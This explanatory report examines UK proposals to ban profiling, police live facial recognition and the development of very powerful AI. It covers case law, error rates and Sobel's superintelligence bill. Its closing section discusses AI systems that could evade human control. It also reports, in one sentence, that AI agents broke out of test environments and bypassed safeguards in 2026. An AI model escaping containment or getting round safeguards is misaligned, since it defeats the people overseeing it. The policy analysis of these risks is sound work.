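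Data protection law used to prohibit organisations from making fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract required it or legislation allowed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may now generally make such decisions using most types of data, if they inform people and allow them to comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Police and prisons have similar but separate rules.

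Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports that Carlo said the Act had "decimated" people's protections. The change makes less difference to the public systems described here than that suggests, because both the old and new rules cover only decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Prison staff confirm security categories and caseworkers review suspicious claims, so the prison service and the DWP can say that neither set of rules applies.

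The 2025 Act gives courts some basis for doubting that human involvement in a decision was meaningful, because anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. British courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the government to clarify and strengthen the rules on automated decisions, which could protect more people than a ban that defines profiling narrowly.

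### What "inappropriate" could mean

A Bill could define inappropriate profiling by the data it uses. Parliament might forbid scores that use ethnicity, health records or a person's history as a victim. An inspector could check compliance fairly easily, but postcodes and intelligence reports may reveal much of the same information. The rule could also exclude useful information. Some of the ministry's tools factor in whether a person is having psychiatric treatment, and a probation officer may need to know that to help.

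Defining inappropriate profiling by its effect would be more thorough, because the definition would cover any discriminatory or disproportionate profiling, however it was designed. But the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act already make such profiling unlawful for public bodies. Courts can also use Article 8 to stop a large system without a list of banned practices. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government programme that profiled people for welfare fraud, because the legislation behind it was not transparent and verifiable enough. The judges did not rule out using new technology against fraud.

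Parliament could instead specify the decisions that a score must not influence. It might ban police from using predictions about people with no convictions, or ban anyone from using a score when deciding whether to charge a person. The second rule would have made the Durham tool illegal. OASys could still help staff plan courses and supervision, and Parliament would have to decide openly whether it should also influence bail. This seems the most workable approach, since a police force could tell in advance what it must not do. It would also be much narrower than the committee's wording.

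A ban on "inappropriate" profiling might be workable even if the law didn't define the word. British employers commit a crime if they fail to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable", and that standard has worked for decades. But it has been applied through many years of inspections and court cases, and it governs how careful employers must be in work that remains legal. "Inappropriate" would have to determine which profiling was illegal altogether.

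Whoever defined "inappropriate" would also have to be independent of the people running the systems. The largest profilers in the Joint Committee's examples are government departments and police forces, so ministers would be drafting a ban on their own tools. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in policing and justice, proposed independent committees to review high-stakes uses. The West Midlands ethics committee is an existing example, but it can only advise the police force. A national committee would need the power to refuse uses, and it would then be running something close to the Joint Committee's approval tier.

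The history of the Gangs Matrix is the best argument for something stronger than existing law. The Metropolitan Police set up this database in 2012 to score people for their risk of gang violence, and most of those on it were Black men and boys. In 2018, the data protection regulator found serious breaches of the law. After a legal challenge, the force accepted in 2022 that the database had been operating unlawfully, but did not close it until 2024. The Matrix was already illegal, but a new prohibition could have helped if it had come with a regulator able to inspect the database early and close it without waiting for a lawsuit.

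Weaker duties are not working well either. Central government departments are supposed to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but a Guardian article cited by Privacy International reported in November 2024 that they were failing to do so. The prison service did publish a record for the Violence in Prisons Estimator, but the Prison Reform Trust points out that the record refers to a thorough evaluation of bias without including the results. Publishing the results would need no new law and would help Parliament judge whether the tool should be banned.

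## Inappropriate use of biometric data

The Joint Committee on Human Rights lists "inappropriate" uses of biometric data, as well as "inappropriate" profiling, among the practices it wants banned. The harms in its summary include the use of AI to "scan and recognise people's faces in public places without their consent". British police already do this on a large scale, so banning it would have a more immediate effect than most of the other proposed bans.

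### How a face becomes an alert

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has used live facial recognition operationally since 2020. The system compares the faces of people who walk past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for.

Software first finds each face in the video and corrects for its size and angle. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person but not for pictures of different people. The software has already made templates from the watchlist photographs, so it can compare a new template with all of them almost at once.

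One common way to compare two templates, a and b, is to treat each as an arrow and measure the angle between them:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score s approaches 1 as the arrows' directions become more alike. The Met's supplier may use another formula, but its software also gives each pair of templates a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold, the system alerts officers, who compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. Otherwise it deletes the passer-by's template immediately and blurs the face on screen. The judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) set out these steps in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, their ruling on the Met's policy.

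Suppose a wanted man scores 0.71 against his custody photograph and his brother scores 0.65 against it (both figures are invented). At a threshold of 0.64, the system flags both men. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would stop it flagging the brother, but it would then miss the wanted man on a day when bad light cut his score to 0.68. The Met has used a threshold of 0.64 since late July 2024, up from 0.6.

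A longer watchlist also leads to more false matches, because each extra name is another person whom a passer-by might resemble. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a public research institute, tested the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 60,000 when the list had 1,000 names, and one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. The Met's lists in 2023 and 2024 had about 10,000 to 17,000 names.

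### Identification, categorisation and face databases

Live facial recognition is a form of identification because it searches for one face among many. Police call it retrospective facial recognition when they search later, using a still from a security camera or doorbell. Face unlock on a phone is much more limited because it only checks one face against one stored template. The phone's owner has also chosen to use it.

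Categorisation sorts people into groups and, like emotion recognition, does not require their names. A camera might estimate the age and sex of a shop's customers, or guess their ethnicity.

Building a face database is a separate activity from identifying people, but it makes identification possible. Police using a watchlist of 15,000 people can identify only those people, whereas a company that has collected billions of photographs from the internet can identify almost anyone, including someone who has never had contact with the police.

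### Errors and ethnicity

False matches are often more common in some ethnic groups than in others. In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or Black faces than two white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs matter. A network trained on few Black faces may learn less about what distinguishes them and give two different people a high similarity score.

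The Met's software did better in tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found no statistically significant differences by gender or race at a threshold of 0.6. Nobody challenged that finding in court, but false matches were so rare that the test could have missed a moderate difference. At lower thresholds, the laboratory found that the software wrongly matched Black people more often.

Results from the street are less reassuring. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a gap, but the result is hard to attribute to chance. About 14% of Londoners are Black. Even if 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, eight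 or more out of ten would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

Racial disparities in false matches may come from the watchlist as well as the algorithm. A false match requires someone on the list who looks similar, and people tend to resemble others of their own ethnicity. If Black people are over-represented on the list, Black passers-by will have more chances to be matched to the wrong person even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, so testing the software alone would not reveal the problem.

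Racial bias has been a much bigger problem in retrospective searches. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the algorithm that police used to search the national database of custody photographs. At one setting, the algorithm returned a false match for 5.5% of Black people, 4.0% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, the Home Office (2026) announced that forces could start using a replacement in 2027 and described it as highly accurate and without bias.

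### What the cameras have found

SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in London in 2025, the latest full year with figures, and made 1,010 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts that year, none of which led to an arrest. Results depend heavily on the place and the watchlist, as two other deployments show. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes results from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) covers a British Transport Police pilot at some of the city's busiest stations.

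| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, all of 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 | About 3,500 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| British Transport Police pilot | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0 | No arrests |

At the Met's usual rate, the station cameras would have led to about 95 arrests. They did not produce a single correct alert.

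When the cameras flag someone, it is usually the right person. The Met's system produced 453 alerts in the last months of 2024, and none was false. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Sussex scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all correct. This is far more accurate than a risk score for serious violence can be, because the software only has to recognise a face, not predict what the person will do.

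A correct alert may still lead the police to stop someone who has done nothing wrong since being added to the list. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or notification rules.

### The argument over its use

The police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The Met used it to make more than 2,100 arrests between the start of 2024 and April 2026, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. Its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, argues that the technology saves officers' time, that signs tell the public it is in use, and that around 80% of Londoners support it.

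These are substantial benefits, though the arrest figures do not show how many suspects officers would have found in other ways. The Home Office also points to a 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon during the pilot compared with the year before. Crime may have fallen for other reasons, so comparing Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras would be more informative.

Big Brother Watch compares facial recognition cameras to a digital police line-up that people may join without realising it. In its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), the group objects that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation. Its director, Silkie Carlo, fears that people will avoid protests if cameras might identify them there.

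The civil liberties group Liberty and The Times found 1,600 instances of police putting images of children aged 12 to 18 on watchlists. The committee wrote to the Home Secretary about this in December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK rights committee questions police use of FRT on children, bias report*.

The disagreement has grown as the Met has moved from vans to fixed cameras. In June 2026 it announced dozens for central London that would scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, called on the force to pause until Parliament had passed a law. The Met instead planned to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026).

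### Bridges and the challenge to the Met

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident and former councillor, took South Wales Police to court over its use of live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The force's policies did not make clear whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras, so individual officers had too much discretion. The force's data protection assessment and its checks for bias were also inadequate.

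But Bridges lost on proportionality. The court considered the effect on him negligible, since he was not on the watchlist and officers did not stop him. It added that this small effect did not carry more weight just because many other people had experienced it too. Critics of mass scanning would say they object to it precisely because it affects so many people.

The ruling poses a problem for anyone who wants to ban live facial recognition as incompatible with human rights. A police force can correct an inadequate legal basis by writing better rules, so supporters of a ban have to argue that better rules would not be enough.

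The next major case began in February 2024, when the Met's cameras near London Bridge wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people at risk from violence. The software had matched him with his brother, for whom a court had issued an arrest warrant. Officers doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He eventually proved his identity with a picture of his passport.

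The Met paid Thompson a settlement and replaced its policy in September 2024. He and Carlo then challenged the new policy, and the High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. Holgate and Farbey found that the policy set clear enough limits. The Met may use the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that someone on the list will be present. A crime hotspot is an area a few hundred metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that part of London. An authorising officer must also consider whether each deployment is proportionate.

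The claimants accepted that the police could use the technology, and did not ask the judges to decide whether the policy was proportionate. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this left significant questions unanswered. One of them is whether a permanent network of cameras can be justified by the same reasoning as the occasional use of a camera van.

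The Strasbourg court was stricter in a more extreme case, *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), ruling against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester on the Moscow metro. The judges held that live facial recognition needed the highest level of justification. That standard would make using cameras to find peaceful protesters very hard to defend, though it does not rule out using them to search for a rape suspect.

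### The Home Office's proposed law

The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026, and responded on 4 November. In its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body. The Police Reform Bill would contain the rules for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

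The oversight body could ask a court to stop a police force that broke the rules from using the technology. Independent testers would have to check systems for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office also plans a code of practice for police and another for businesses, including shops.

The main legal limit would require use to be proportionate and led by intelligence. The Home Office says this means officers must believe wanted people "could be present" in the area. That could be true of almost any busy street in London, so the limit will do little to restrict use unless the Bill or the code requires better evidence.

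The ICO supports police use of facial recognition if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent, according to its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). The government's plans would regulate live facial recognition and would probably help it spread. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, an existing watchdog, welcomed the plans but asked for details of the oversight.

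### Data protection and Clearview AI

Under UK data protection law, an organisation that uses biometric data to identify someone needs both an ordinary legal basis and an extra condition, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest that legislation recognises. Under separate rules, police who don't have the person's consent can use biometric data to identify them only if doing so is strictly necessary for law enforcement and meets a further condition.

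In February 2024 the ICO used data protection law to order the outsourcing company Serco to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record when staff at its leisure centres arrived and left. The practice had affected more than 2,000 employees, and Serco had not offered them a clear alternative. The ICO pointed out that ID cards would have served the same purpose.

The American company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them, then sold access to a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets matching pictures with links to the pages they came from, which often reveal the stranger's name.

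In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview just over £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, ruling that the ICO had no authority over the company because its customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, which the tribunal considered beyond the reach of UK law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back for a decision on the remaining issues.

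An explicit ban on scraping faces would remove the need to argue about whether the practice is fair, but it would not make an American company obey. A ban on using a database of scraped faces would at least bind customers in Britain, including the police.

### The three EU bans

Article 5(1)(e) of the EU AI Act prohibits supplying or using AI that creates or expands facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security cameras. Clearview's method is the obvious example. Under the European Commission's guidelines, police may search online for pictures of a particular suspect, because that is targeted. The ban also does not cover collecting faces to train an image generator that does not identify anyone.

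Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It would prohibit a camera system that inferred whether shoppers were Muslim, but not one that estimated their age. The article exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some categorisation by law enforcement. A developer can therefore label photographs by ethnicity to test whether its software is biased.

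Article 5(1)(h) deals with live facial recognition, which the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification. It bans police from using it in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
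- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes on the Act's list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, the member state must first have passed a law that allows it. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in an emergency, when police have 24 hours to apply. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. Nobody may make a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based on the match alone.

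The ban applies only to live searches by police and others doing law enforcement work. Other rules cover shops and retrospective police searches, but police cannot avoid the ban by delaying a live search for a few minutes.

### A Saturday in Lewisham

Suppose the Met parks a van on a high street in Lewisham, south-east London, in an area that qualifies as a theft hotspot. The watchlist has 15,000 names, and 15,000 people walk past during the day. At the Met's 2025 rates, officers would make about four arrests that day and would get a false alert on roughly one such day in twenty.

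The EU's ban on scraping would not apply if the watchlist consisted of custody photographs. Its ban on inferring sensitive traits would not apply either, because the software looks for particular people and does not sort the crowd by race or religion.

Most of the watchlist would be illegal under Article 5(1)(h). It might include a woman who missed a court hearing for shoplifting, but theft is not among the Act's serious crimes. It might also include a sex offender who is obeying a court order and is not a suspect. The police could look for a man suspected of rape, but they would need approval from a court or independent body, and the Met's own authorising officer is neither. They would also need a reason to look for him in Lewisham that day.

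The EU rule mainly limits whom the police may look for and how often they can use the cameras. A deployment that met its conditions could still scan the same 15,000 people from the same van, so the rule does little for the privacy of those who walk past one. Holgate and Farbey made a related point about the Met's policy. If the police can already use the list to locate some people, adding others does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by, although this does increase the risk of a false match.

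### What the committee's wording would ban

The wording alone does not outlaw live facial recognition, because a police force could argue that its use was appropriate. The outcome would depend on the test Parliament chose.

If facial recognition required consent, the Lewisham deployment would be illegal however short its watchlist, because the police cannot ask every passer-by for permission and a man wanted for rape would refuse. The committee's complaint about scanning faces without consent suggests that it wanted such a rule. However, it wrote to the Home Secretary to ask about safeguards, oversight and plans for legislation, according to the CADE Project's *UK human rights committee questions police use of facial recognition on children*. These questions suggest that it more likely wanted tighter limits than a complete ban.

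As with profiling, a proportionality test would add little to existing law, and the Met would probably keep its facial recognition vans. A list of permitted purposes, like the EU's, would have a much clearer effect. It would stop the police from scanning crowds for shoplifters but let them look for murderers and missing children. It would also prevent some of the arrests they now make, and Parliament would have to openly accept this.

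Untargeted scraping is a stronger candidate for an outright ban. The Met deletes the templates of people who do not match, but a company like Clearview keeps everyone's. People cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. Supporters can reply that such databases have helped American police identify abused children. A ban could include a narrow exception for those cases, but somebody would still have to keep the whole population's faces on file.

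The definition of biometric data could also leave a gap in a ban. In UK data protection law, the term covers only data that allows or confirms someone's unique identification, while the AI Act's definition has no such condition. If a Bill used the UK definition, a shop whose camera guessed customers' ethnicity but was too crude to identify individuals could argue that the camera did not use biometric data.

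## Very powerful AI systems that could escape human control

The committee's most ambitious ban is on building AI that people might be unable to stop. The passage that Rijo quotes would forbid anyone to develop or provide "very powerful AI systems", such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, "which risk causing widespread and very serious harm". Whether the ban covers all AGI depends on whether that last clause describes all such systems or limits the ban to those that carry this risk.

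### What the passage covers

There is no comma before "which", so the clause would usually be read as limiting the ban to very powerful systems that carry this risk. On that reading, a company could lawfully build AGI that didn't carry the risk. With a comma, the clause would describe all very powerful systems, and building any AGI would be illegal.

A missing comma is a weak basis for deciding what companies may build, and the committee presumably chose AGI and superintelligence as its examples because it considers them dangerous. The two readings hardly differ for superintelligence, since nobody has shown how to prove that a system far cleverer than its makers is safe. They differ a lot for AGI, because a system as able as a good lawyer or programmer might not be able to overpower the people who run it.

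The word "risk" needs a threshold too, because any powerful system carries some risk. A Bill would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof. If prosecutors had to prove that a system was dangerous, a company could keep building it until the evidence appeared. If the company had to prove that it was safe, the ban would work like the committee's prior approval scheme with a very demanding test.

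The passage gives "the capacity to evade effective human control" as an example of harm. A capacity isn't really a harm, but the wording is sensible because it means a system could be illegal for being able to escape, even before it tried to.

The committee would ban the development of these systems, whereas for the other items on its list it would ban use. In *Superintelligent AI*, a speech to the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones (2026) gave the main reason for the difference. He argued that regulating how people use AI, which ministers prefer, fails once a system surpasses human intelligence in every field, because by then nobody controls it. Oddly, the committee's passage on these systems does not mention use. A British bank that ran its business on an illegal American AGI might therefore break no law, although the American supplier would.

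### Where the idea came from

On 17 December 2025, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville asked the Joint Committee on Human Rights for this ban. According to the committee's transcript, he recommended that the UK declare the creation of uncontrolled general superintelligence a national security threat and ban its development domestically, and he hoped other countries would follow. He argued that no AI company had explained how it would control such a system, and compared the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest humans to the gap between humans and squirrels. He said the research could restart if somebody found a way to control superintelligence indefinitely.

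Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave evidence beside him and was more sceptical. Sir Desmond Swayne asked them to rate their concern about superintelligence and the right to life from one to ten. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven". Mollick chose four or five, but told members not to let his five discourage them from listening to those who said eleven. He did not ask for a ban, but wanted a body that followed the newest models closely and could respond fast, because the harm they will do is very hard to predict.

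In January 2026 Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI designs, warned the Joint Committee on Human Rights that today's systems, left unchecked, could have catastrophic consequences, including loss of life. In his view companies patch faults one by one, though there is no end to them, and an arms race discourages companies from fixing the underlying problem. He nevertheless proposed measures short of a ban, namely compulsory independent audits with full access to models and training data, and protection for whistleblowers. LawZero also plans to develop its own design, a "scientist AI" with no goals beyond its instructions, into one of the most capable systems of its time. A ban on all very powerful AI would make it illegal to do that in Britain.

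Only three of the six members at Yampolskiy's session, Lord Alton, Lord Murray and Swayne, were still on the committee when it published its report. Alex Sobel did not attend, but two days before the session he had called for regulation in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025).

Lord Fairfax of Cameron raised the same danger in the House of Lords on 8 January, when he opened a debate by quoting a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). The committee's phrase about evading human control is very similar.

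Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, with support from the campaign group ControlAI, asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard (2026), Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford backed one. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term. Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable, and Lord Stevenson of Balmacara wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the technology. None of the six disputed that AI needs some rules.

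### Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026, the day before the committee agreed its report. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter also asked Burnham to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a treaty.

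Sobel's bill does not have government support. Its second reading, the first chance for a full debate, was due on 13 November. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described an upcoming debate as the first of its kind, so MPs had probably not debated the bill by then.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for Sobel, defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state, regardless of how it scores on intelligence tests. The term covers an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

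Intentionally developing, deploying or operating such a system, or recklessly developing one, would carry a sentence of up to life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A court would have to order the model destroyed unless investigators needed it as evidence.

Because testing for a superintelligence only once it exists would be too late, the bill also restricts steps that might lead to one. It names four "precursor skills" that an AI system might exercise without meaningful human direction: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data. Large suppliers of computing power would keep registers of their customers.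 The bill would ban outright any attempt to substantially automate AI research, with the same maximum sentence.

These controls would affect companies with no interest in superintelligence. Suppose a London firm trains a model to break into banks' computers, with the banks' permission, so they can fix the weaknesses it finds. The firm wants the model to work without human help, so the training is designed to improve a precursor skill. Read literally, this counts under the bill as facilitating superintelligence, even if the model can do nothing else. The bill also rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. A minister could write regulations allowing some defensive research, but the wording of the main offence would still be a problem for the firm.

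The bill's justification is national security, as Yampolskiy's was. Human rights mainly limit what the bill covers. For example, its definition of dangerous manipulation excludes persuading people to do things that the right to freedom of expression protects. The committee called for a similar ban, but extended it to AGI and based it on human rights.

### The right to life and the loss of control

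The report's summary focuses on equality, privacy and effective remedies, and gives no separate argument for banning very powerful AI. The most natural basis for a ban is Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to life, which Swayne had raised with Yampolskiy. Article 2 forbids the state to kill people except in narrow circumstances and requires it to protect them from others.

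The Strasbourg court applied that duty to dangerous industries in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004). In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The court held that Turkey had violated Article 2, and that states must regulate how dangerous activities are licensed, run and supervised.

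A supporter of the ban can argue that advanced AI is also a dangerous activity, and that experts have warned about it. On this view, supervision will not be enough because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so the state can protect life only by banning its development.

It is hard to say whether the danger is real enough to trigger the duty. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. Strasburger told the Lords that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but the published figure was 48%, just under half. These estimates are closer to informed guesses than to measurements of methane. But the stakes are so high that even small probabilities matter. A 1% chance of killing everyone in the UK is an expected loss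 of nearly 700,000 lives.

According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards in 2026. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain even their current systems, but not that a future system would kill people.

Even if the danger is real enough for Article 2 to apply, the government would still have a choice of methods. The Strasbourg court does not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on states, and it usually lets them decide how to regulate a hazard. Licensing, inspections and a power to shut down a laboratory might well satisfy the court. Britain could breach Article 2 by doing nothing about a serious and known danger, but it is much harder to argue that Article 2 requires a ban.

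Opponents of a ban can also appeal to the right to life. If advanced AI would find cures for fatal diseases, delaying it would mean that people die who could have been saved. The state has no general duty to develop every possible medicine, so this argument has less legal force than one based on a known threat to life, but Parliament would have to take it seriously.

Supporters have another, probably better, argument based on loss of control. Article 1 of the Convention obliges states to secure everyone's rights, which they do through police, courts and elected governments. If an AI system could defeat those institutions, there would be no one to enforce any right, even if nobody died. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence in almost exactly these terms. The argument still depends on how likely such a system is, but it explains why a human rights committee would care about a danger that sounds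 more like a defence matter.

A ban on this ground need not be permanent. Yampolskiy would lift the ban if control became possible. This fits the Council of Europe drafters' advice that states should review bans as safeguards improve. Hunt's term, "moratorium", describes a ban that can be lifted better than "prohibited practice" does.

### Defining the thing to ban

Researchers have no agreed test for AGI. Tarassenko told the Lords about a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, which runs from "emerging" AI, which he compared to an unskilled person, to AI that outperforms every human. The scale separates general systems from narrow ones, which do one kind of task. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has reached the top level for narrow systems, but in January 2026 he placed general AI at the bottom level. He also said that "general AGI" was likely to arrive with the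 next generation of leading models. If he was right, a ban on all AGI could soon cover products that British companies use.

Yampolskiy suggested looking at the training data. He said a general superintelligence needs basically all available data, while a narrow system for biology might need only DNA. An inspector could check this fairly easily. But ordinary chatbots also learn from very diverse data, so the rule would identify general systems without distinguishing the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

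The definition in Sobel's bill is better because it focuses on the danger, but "circumvent" could be read too broadly. A capable hacking system might get around the police and seriously damage national security without being superintelligent in any ordinary sense. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a bill in the US Congress, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

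In the Lords, Hunt repeated Baroness Harding's point about research on human embryos. In the 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on embryos more than 14 days old, although, by Hunt's account, scientists could then keep embryos alive for only two days. Parliament made that limit law in 1990. This is a good precedent for setting a rule before the technology arrives, but AI has no measure of danger as clear as an embryo's age.

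Waiting for better definitions is also risky, because AI progress is hard to predict and Parliament might not spot AGI even a few years before it appeared. Mollick told the committee that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while industry insiders gave it 8%. Two companies' systems reached gold standard in 2025.

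### A national ban and developers abroad

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and Sobel's bill would not apply to work done wholly outside the UK. A British ban would not protect people in the UK from a system that escaped from a data centre in Texas. Neville-Jones expected the US to refuse to regulate AI development while Donald Trump is president, and to obstruct others that try.

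Still, a British ban would affect at least one major laboratory, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and is openly trying to build AGI. On the wider reading, the ban would outlaw its main project. Hunt reported that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. A ban in Britain alone wouldn't meet that condition. DeepMind could move the work to California, where British inspectors would have no authority, and the world would be no safer.

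Most supporters therefore treat a national ban as a first step towards a treaty. Sobel's bill would require the government to seek one and to arrange at least two ministerial meetings a year. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies have also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that advanced AI needs international rules, though this does not mean they want a ban.

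Hunt pointed to the treaty against chemical weapons, and Clement-Jones to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. The protocol began with about two dozen countries and did not have universal membership until 2009, although Clement-Jones said that every country signed it within two years. It is still an encouraging example, but manufacturers could replace the chemicals it banned, and few AI companies would accept a narrow medical program as a replacement for AGI. Inspectors would also find it harder to verify what a data centre was training than what a factory was producing.

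In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). But Pinsent Masons thought the proposal was unlikely to progress because it conflicts with the agenda of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

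Under human rights law, a country's small contribution to a problem does not fully excuse it from acting. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that one state's greenhouse gas emissions were too minor to matter. However, each tonne of emissions avoided anywhere reduces warming a little, while stopping one AI laboratory may achieve much less if its rivals build the same thing.

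A related difficulty is that a ban could block useful systems. Yampolskiy argued that companies could still make billions, perhaps trillions, from narrow tools, and gave DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins as an example. That is true of some fields, but several of Mollick's examples came from general systems. He described a World Bank study in Nigeria that used a general chatbot as a tutor and found large gains in learning. While a ban limited to superintelligence would not affect such systems, a ban on AGI could stop their successors, and the committee would need to explain why the extra safety was worth that loss.

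### What the EU requires instead

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has no ban on AGI or superintelligence. The Act instead places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that a highly capable model could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is capable enough to count if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For a common type of language model, a rough estimate of the number of operations is

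C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 500 billion values and 10 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold. A model with 70 billion values and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 and fall below it.

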